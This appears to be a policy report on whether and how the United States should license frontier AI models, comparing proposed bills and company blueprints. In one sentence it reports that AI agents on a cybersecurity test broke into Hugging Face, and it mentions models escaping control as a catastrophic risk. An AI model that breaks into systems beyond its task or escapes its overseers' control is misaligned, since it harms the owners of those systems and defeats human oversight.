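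### Do lasting approval laws need a disaster?

Many scholars think that new regulation follows tragedies. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) sets out one version of this view, in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to act. American drug law seems to fit this account well.

The bill that became the 1938 drug law had been stuck in Congress for about four years when Massengill's liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. According to FDA's *Part II*, the outcry changed the bill's drug provisions and got it passed. But Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, notes that legislators had already settled most of their arguments by 1937. Officials, journalists and women's clubs had spent years preparing the law before the disaster.

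Similarly, in 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver used the thalidomide scandal to pass a drug reform he already wanted. His bill was losing momentum when he alerted the press to thalidomide in July, and both houses passed the final version unanimously in October. Its best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective.

Other approval laws have lasted even though no single disaster prompted them. Congress started licensing private nuclear reactors in 1954, before any company had built a commercial one. California authorised permits for driverless cars in 2012, when they had hurt almost nobody. Aircraft certification dates from 1926, and the aviation industry lobbied for it because frequent crashes were frightening customers away. In all three cases companies got something they wanted. The nuclear law, for example, ended a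 government monopoly.

Disasters can also lead to rules weaker than pre-approval. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress made American plants disclose their hazardous chemicals but did not require approval for them. Patashnik and Zelizer warned in 2013 that opponents of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, would find it easier to call the law unnecessary once the crisis had passed. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the law's strictest supervision.

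So a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting approval law. It mostly helps people who already have a bill written. Supporters of AI licensing should draft a careful statute before an accident, because legislators in a hurry will pass whatever is available.

### The incidents and elections of 2026

AI systems caused several alarming incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to an August investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. None of these incidents had the political effect of the sulfanilamide poisonings, which killed identifiable people, many of them children, and led to a new law within a year.

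Polls show strong support for regulation, but much of it predates these incidents. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, including 61 percent of Republicans. Overall support was already 60 percent in December 2025, so the events of 2026 can explain only a small part of it. Navigator is a progressive group, but Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, also found in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation.

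People can want AI regulated without wanting licences. A July poll came closer to measuring support for licensing. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. Navigator also found that Americans most trusted independent experts, outside both government and industry, to regulate AI. A licensing office run by political appointees might therefore be less popular than these polls suggest.

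Few people vote based on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but a person can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without having any view on who should approve a model.

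The election did weaken one of the industry's sources of influence, its super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money. Those funded by crypto and AI interests spent $250 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that by 4 November their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided so far. Fairshake, the main crypto group, still advertised wins in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that these groups' influence in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of them.

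The losses do not prove that voters were punishing AI companies. Stan reports that most Republicans lost in the closest races even when they had money from the AI network that wants stronger safeguards. A national swing to the Democrats explains both sets of defeats.

The election result makes an AI law more likely, but Democrats cannot pass one alone. Hashim's early count gave them up to 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever passed. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that Democrats also disagree among themselves. A licensing law would therefore need Republican votes until at least 2029. That requirement makes the law harder to pass now but could help it last. Patashnik and Zelizer cite evidence that Congress is more likely to amend laws that passed over heavy opposition.

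### The case against licensing frontier AI

Opponents reject the comparison with medicine. Castro argues that a drug acts on the body while a model supplies information, so approving models is closer to approving books. Former security officials already have to submit their books for review, and even that narrow rule has caused years of disputes over delays.

They also doubt that a licence addresses the real problem. Attackers already break into hospitals and banks without advanced AI, through old software flaws that nobody has fixed. Castro thinks the government should help secure this software and give CAISI more money to test models, while leaving companies free to release them. Delaying releases would keep useful tools from defenders, and a start-up with six months of cash might not survive the wait.

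Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and serves it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A captured agency could still cause delays if it dealt quickly with large companies whose staff it knows and slowly with newcomers, which would be worse than capture or delay alone.

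An American licence would not bind Chinese developers, whose downloadable models are only months behind the best. Smaller countries have even less leverage. Ritchie and colleagues warn that companies might avoid Britain if its rules were too strict, so that the British public would lose the benefits of AI while the global risk hardly changed. Chinese competition is a weaker objection to a rule that applies only at release, because a company waiting for approval could keep using its model for its own research. It would still lose sales, which help pay for the next model.

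### The case for it

Supporters reply that competition prevents companies from being as careful as they would like. If one developer spends two extra months on tests, its customers may move to a rival. Requiring every developer to pass the same tests removes that disadvantage. Companies could agree on a delay among themselves, but competition law makes such agreements risky, and any company could break the agreement.

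The burden would also fall on few companies. Belfield expected only a handful to train frontier models, each once or twice a year. The recent pace of releases makes that estimate look low, though many releases are variations on one model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that developers would have to argue that a model was safe before building it, which might change what they built. An agency could also update the technical rules without waiting for Congress.

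Supporters gained another argument in June 2026, when companies faced approval decisions without the protections of a licensing law. In PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), Paul Lekas of a software trade group says there is a "real need for a formal process", and Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calls the government's approach "almost vibes-based". Anyone who expects governments to intervene in a crisis with or without a licensing law has good reason to want the rules written beforehand.

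Much of the remaining disagreement is about the size of the risk. Suppose an agency carries out 20 full reviews a year and each delay costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, for a total of $20 billion a year. If the disaster the reviews might prevent would cost $1 trillion, they are worthwhile only if they cut its yearly probability by more than two percentage points. Nobody can estimate that reduction with confidence, and it would be close to zero if the tests could not detect the danger.

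### Rewarding friends and controlling speech

Critics on the left and right fear that officials would use model approval for political ends. Loesel, of a free-market think tank in Florida, says the conditions for approval could expand. One administration might ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one might ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress also worries about early access. Under a secret scheme, officials could call the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and let it use a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats. They could also delay one company's model and approve one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration had already issued an order against "woke AI", so pressure over the content of models'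 answers is a realistic concern.

Loesel proposes keeping testing voluntary. This would remove the formal veto but not necessarily the leverage, since OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after only a request. The Center for American Progress proposes compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to override restrictions, whichever law officials use to impose them.

Each of these has limits. Disclosure works best when there are many decisions to compare, but a licensing office might deal with only ten developers. If it approved one developer's model in 20 days and a rival's in 40, the second model might simply have been harder to test. Courts help only companies that are willing to sue, and an adviser to frontier laboratories said in June that companies were "walking on eggshells" because they feared export controls.

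A congressional override is a weak check on the president. Since 1983, the Supreme Court has required Congress to pass a law to cancel an executive decision, and the president can veto that law. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A time limit, which emergency orders need anyway, would instead require the president to act to keep a decision in force.

None of this would stop an administration from approving a friend's dangerous model. Giving every developer the same tests would make that harder.

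### What companies said and what they paid for

In 2023 several AI companies supported licensing in principle. Microsoft backed Sam Altman's call for a licensing agency, while Google preferred to rely on existing regulators. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position and told senators that requiring prior approval would be "disastrous". According to *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation in September 2026. Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

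| Period | What leaders said | What companies or their leaders did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Altman asked for a licensing agency | OpenAI lobbied the EU to ease duties on general-purpose AI, as *Time* magazine reported |
| 2025 | Altman called prior approval "disastrous" | Leading the Future, a super PAC network for light regulation, launched with about $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, among others |
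| June 2026 | Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe releases under a statute | Public First, a network with significant Anthropic backing, spent about $15 million on a candidate who had co-written New York's AI safety law |
| September and October 2026 | Leaders asked for federal legislation, and Altman said AI money in politics was not working | Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter |

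The candidate in the third row, Alex Bores, lost his primary. Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the issue.

The right-hand column needs careful reading. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave to Leading the Future, but personal donations are not a corporate position. American lobbying reports list the subjects a company discussed and what it spent, but not which side it took. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, see the missing donations as a sign of trouble for the network, but donors may also have thought it already had enough money.

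A company can support federal legislation without supporting approval before release. It could want a national law mainly to replace stricter state laws, which is one of Leading the Future's aims. Companies' support for "regulation" is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a licence. Their comments on the wording of a particular bill would be much better evidence.

### Designing a rule that keeps its supporters

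When an agency publishes its decisions with reasons and test results, outsiders have grounds to trust it and can spot favouritism more easily. Publishing takes staff time, because somebody has to remove commercial secrets and anything that would help an attacker. It may also make officials more cautious, because opponents can quote the published decision if an approval goes wrong.

Licence holders need a benefit they would lose if the law ended. Belfield suggests giving only participating companies access to the newest AI chips. Legal certainty is another possible benefit. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2008, makers of medical devices that went through the FDA's full approval process have had broad protection from lawsuits under state law over the approved design. AI companies would probably value such protection highly, but people harmed by a licensed model would lose a way to get compensation,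 and developers would have less reason to exceed the agency's standard. A narrower benefit, such as protection from extra state testing requirements, would harm the public less.

The benefit should also start early. An agency could offer provisional licences for existing models within months, so companies would have a benefit to defend before the full duty began. It would have to approve some models on little evidence, and newcomers might reasonably complain that established companies got an easier test.

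Congress can schedule a review of the licensing law every few years to remove requirements that no longer help, but it should not give the law an expiry date. From 2007, high-risk chemical plants needed the Department of Homeland Security to approve their security plans. The House voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme in July 2023, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. If a law continues by default, an outdated requirement may survive for years, but one opponent cannot end the law by blocking a renewal vote.

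Finally, Congress could let state attorneys general enforce the licence requirement. A president could then no longer suspend the law by telling federal officials to ignore it, as happened with the TikTok ban. State officials seem willing to act, since Hashim and Irwin report that eight of them sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to children. But companies could face several lawsuits over one release, some politically motivated. Congress could limit this by letting states sue only over unlicensed releases and having the federal agency alone decide who qualifies for a licence. State enforcement would not help, though, if a hostile administration licensed everybody.

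## Judging the current proposals for frontier models

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any bills on frontier AI. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. They will probably reuse much of the old wording, which needs careful reading because at least one bill that the press described as an approval scheme is not one.

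### Nine questions

The drug, drone, crypto and encryption rules suggest nine questions to ask about any proposal:

1. What kind of legal act creates the duty, and who can undo it?
2. Which models and developers does it cover, and who can move the threshold?
3. What do the tests have to show, and who has to prove it?
4. How long can a review take, and what happens if it is late?
5. Who does the reviewing, and who pays for it?
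6. Can officials keep a model off the market?
7. How soon can a developer challenge a refusal, and before whom?
8. When does an update need a new review?
9. When does somebody have to reconsider the rule, and does it continue if nobody acts?

### Compulsory tests without a veto

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in September 2025. It requires anyone who develops a system with more than 10^26 operations of training compute to "participate" in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over what the department requests, which can include the weights, the code and the training data. A developer that does not comply may not deploy the system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill contains no safety criteria, although Nextgov/FCW's *Senators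 propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it would keep a model off the market until the model met them.

The department would report the risks it found to the developer. It could not refuse a developer that had cooperated, however bad the results. The bill could still lead to licensing, because the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after that. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

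Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would require developers to register a frontier model and give the National Security Agency its weights at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). After receiving a model, the agency's director could only offer guidance. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The bill has no compute threshold and covers any model that performs well, or that somebody could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health.

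OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a clause-by-clause commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Companies would publish their own account of the risks and explain why the remaining ones were acceptable, and large developers would hire an auditor every year. Developers would remain liable for severe harms, and the federal rules would replace state laws on the same risks.

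Another bill would give a new AI Safety Board 45 days' access to models. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, one of its sponsors, argues that Congress should set rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, stopped the bill on 29 September.

### Proposals with a power to block

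Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. According to Khan, the company set out the proposal in a framework published eight days after OpenAI's and in an accompanying essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's models.

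A group of senators came closest to turning a veto into law. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) first reported the terms that Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

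The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. In early September, people interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought this was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

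A bill Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September would go further than licensing by permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A month later, no committee had yet considered amendments to it. After the Hugging Face break-in, one Democrat hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

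The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on bigger developers:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also register, publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor |
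| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a government-licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

None of these duties requires approval of a model. The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while the licensed assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would be in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending.

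The assessor's standard could be very lenient. A model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a popular model brings its users $10 billion of benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If assessors simply compared expected values, the model would pass as long as the chance of disaster was below 1 percent.

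The bill does give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon, certain acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

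A first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state what, if anything, the developer could do to get it lifted. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had none of these limits.

The bill would also stop federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out many repeats of the June letter, but an official could still cite a lesser danger, or the foreign intelligence risk that the Commerce Secretary named in June.

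### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors must check. Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model by Raschka's December calculation, is not one of the six.

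### The answers side by side

Anthropic's proposal is the closest to pre-approval. Warner's bill requires disclosure and access for testing, the AI Safety Board bill provides access, and the Accord is a voluntary audit scheme. The table compares four other proposals.

| Question | S. 2938 | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Testing | Testing, audit and disclosure | Audit and disclosure, with an emergency power | Duty of care with a veto; approval not settled |
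| Legal form | Statute | Proposed statute | Statute, with details in regulations | Statute |
| Scope | Over 10^26 operations; Congress must approve a new definition | Frontier models; threshold undefined | Over 10^26 operations; officials can only raise the threshold | The most advanced models |
| Standard of proof | No pass mark | The company explains why remaining risks are acceptable | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for orders, imminent catastrophic risk | Design aimed at preventing catastrophic risks |
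| Deadline and default | No deadline; effect of an unfinished test unclear | If CAISI is late, the company can release | No review before release; emergency orders lapse | No published text |
| Staff and money | Energy Department; no funding in the bill | A stronger CAISI and private auditors | A Commerce office and private assessors; fees cover only registration | Negotiators disagree about who tests |
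| Power to block | Only developers that do not cooperate | None | Emergency orders | Yes; extent undecided |
| Appeal | None | No refusal to appeal | Hearing first, then a court | Federal court |
| Updates | No clear rule on retesting | Not worked out | New public report after a substantial change | No published text |
| Scheduled review | Yearly plan to Congress; programme ends after seven years | Standards change over time | Yearly review of rules; thresholds every two years | No published text |

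### One release under two bills

Suppose two countries are identical except that one has S. 2938 fully in force and the other has the FRONTIER Act fully in force. In each, a very large developer has a new model ready on day 0 and wants to offer it through its website on day 30. On day 45, testers find that the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer replies that older models give the same help.

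| Event | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the model is ready | The developer gives the Energy Department the weights and code | The developer needs no review of this model |
| Day 30: the planned release | The tests are late, so the developer waits | The assessor's six-monthly report is late, but the developer releases the model and publishes its own report |
| Day 45: the finding | The department reports the danger, and the developer releases the model the same day | The assessor finds the danger and judges it imminent |
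| Day 48 | The public can use the model | The assessor's 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary run out, and the Secretary closes public access |
| A month after release: an update | On day 75 the developer releases it, with no clear duty to test it first | On day 60 the developer offers a safer version and asks the Secretary to lift the order |
| The dispute | The developer has nobody to appeal to, but does not need to | The developer asks for a hearing on day 50, and the Secretary must decide by day 80 |

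S. 2938 keeps a model from the public for 15 days while nobody knows whether it is dangerous, but allows its release on the day the department finds that it is. The developer might not even have to wait, because its lawyers could argue that it was participating in the programme once it had handed over everything the department wanted. The department could reply that participating means letting the tests finish. With penalties of $1 million a day or more, few companies would want to risk a court agreeing with the department.

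Under the FRONTIER Act, the public has the dangerous model for 18 days before the Secretary acts. He could have acted before release if he had known about the danger, but the bill does not guarantee that anyone tests a model by then. If the developer had published the weights on day 30, an order on day 48 could not have recalled the copies.

The developer's defence might fail under the FRONTIER Act. The bill disregards information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model. The developer could instead argue that anyone can ask an older model, citing a different clause that counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so this dispute would come up often, and Congress should settle it in the bill's text.

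The order also covers the updated model, because it applies to modified versions unless the Secretary decides otherwise. He has until day 74 to answer the request to lift the order, and he must lift it if the new version meets the conditions he set. If he refuses, and upholds the order after the hearing on day 80, he can issue a final order that lasts until day 170. If he upholds the first order but doesn't issue a final one, the first order lapses on day 87.

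The developer could ask a court to review the evidence only after a final order. By day 80, the model would have been offline for 32 days, longer than the whole restriction on Anthropic's models in June.

### Where the proposals are weakest

S. 2938 is the proposal most vulnerable in court. A developer could object to a large minimum fine for breaking a duty as vague as "participate". It could also argue that the bill restricts publication for an unlimited time, because it covers open-source releases. The sponsors defend the lack of a pass mark by saying that Congress needs evidence before it regulates. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) describes AI's risks as growing "unchecked and underreported". The need for evidence is a reasonable case for testing first and setting standards later, but it does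 not explain why the bill has no deadline. Congress could fix this by letting a developer release its model a set number of days after handing over the materials.

The bill could also lapse by accident. Its programme expires after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the ban on deploying without participating has no expiry date. If the programme expired, developers would presumably no longer have to participate, though the bill is unclear on this.

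OpenAI's blueprint is most exposed to overload. Khan notes that the test binds companies only as far as CAISI can keep up with their releases, which is the usual weakness of deemed approval. OpenAI would strengthen CAISI, on the principle that elected governments should decide how to manage frontier AI. Khan suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

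The blueprint would also be hard to apply because OpenAI does not define "severe risk", and there is no accepted way to measure two of the dangers it lists, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

Warner's bill has a broad scope that could overload the agency. Developers can often add abilities to a capable model with modest further training, so many models "could be modified" to do something dangerous. To address this, the bill would have an expert board design tests for deciding which models count, and revise them periodically. Until the board had designed those tests, a cautious company would submit all its models to the agency.

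A veto like the ones Anthropic and the Senate negotiators propose would face the hardest free-speech challenge, because officials could block a release over what a model tells people. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, and a veto limited to those risks would be easier to defend than one covering any "unsafe" model. The law would also be more likely to survive a challenge if the government, rather than the company, had to go to court after a refusal. Anthropic is right that the veto should follow a fair and transparent process set by statute, but it leaves the difficult drafting to Congress.

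The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have a similar problem. A developer could challenge the law's constitutionality immediately but would have to wait for a final order to dispute the evidence. The first hearing would be before the Secretary or an officer he chose, though the bill requires the Secretary to prove his case there and show the developer the information he relied on.

An administration unwilling to enforce the FRONTIER Act is probably a greater threat to it than a court. The assessor must report an imminent danger, but the Secretary does not have to act on it. State attorneys general could help guard against federal neglect by suing developers over missing reports or assessments, but they could not issue emergency orders.

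The duty to hire an assessor might also never begin. It starts a year after the government licenses the first assessor able to take a client, and the bill sets no date by which it must start. The EU postponed its duties when standards were late, but under this bill officials could postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. Licensing a single small assessor, however, could start that one-year period for every very large developer. The bill's limits on state AI laws would apply as soon as it passed, a year before most of the federal duties.

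The threshold is another weakness, because officials could raise it but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, they could exempt harmless models but not add a dangerous one trained with less compute. Obernolte responds that the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, and his cosponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praises it for covering only a handful of companies. That keeps costs down for everyone else, but letting officials add individual smaller models, as EU law does, would be safer.

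Some supporters of regulation want more than any audit scheme offers. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The FRONTIER Act only partly meets the first demand, because officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks but developers would choose their own risk thresholds.

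The White House Accord is the easiest proposal to abandon, because a company can leave it and the next president can ignore it without repealing anything. Its advantage is speed. Six companies are due to have auditors three months after it was signed, while the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would start a year after the bill became law. The Accord could also help a later statute by giving auditors practice. But it could equally give Congress a reason to wait, and the senators who were closest to a deal will lose influence over the timetable in January, when Thune stops being majority leader and Cruz stops chairing the Commerce Committee.
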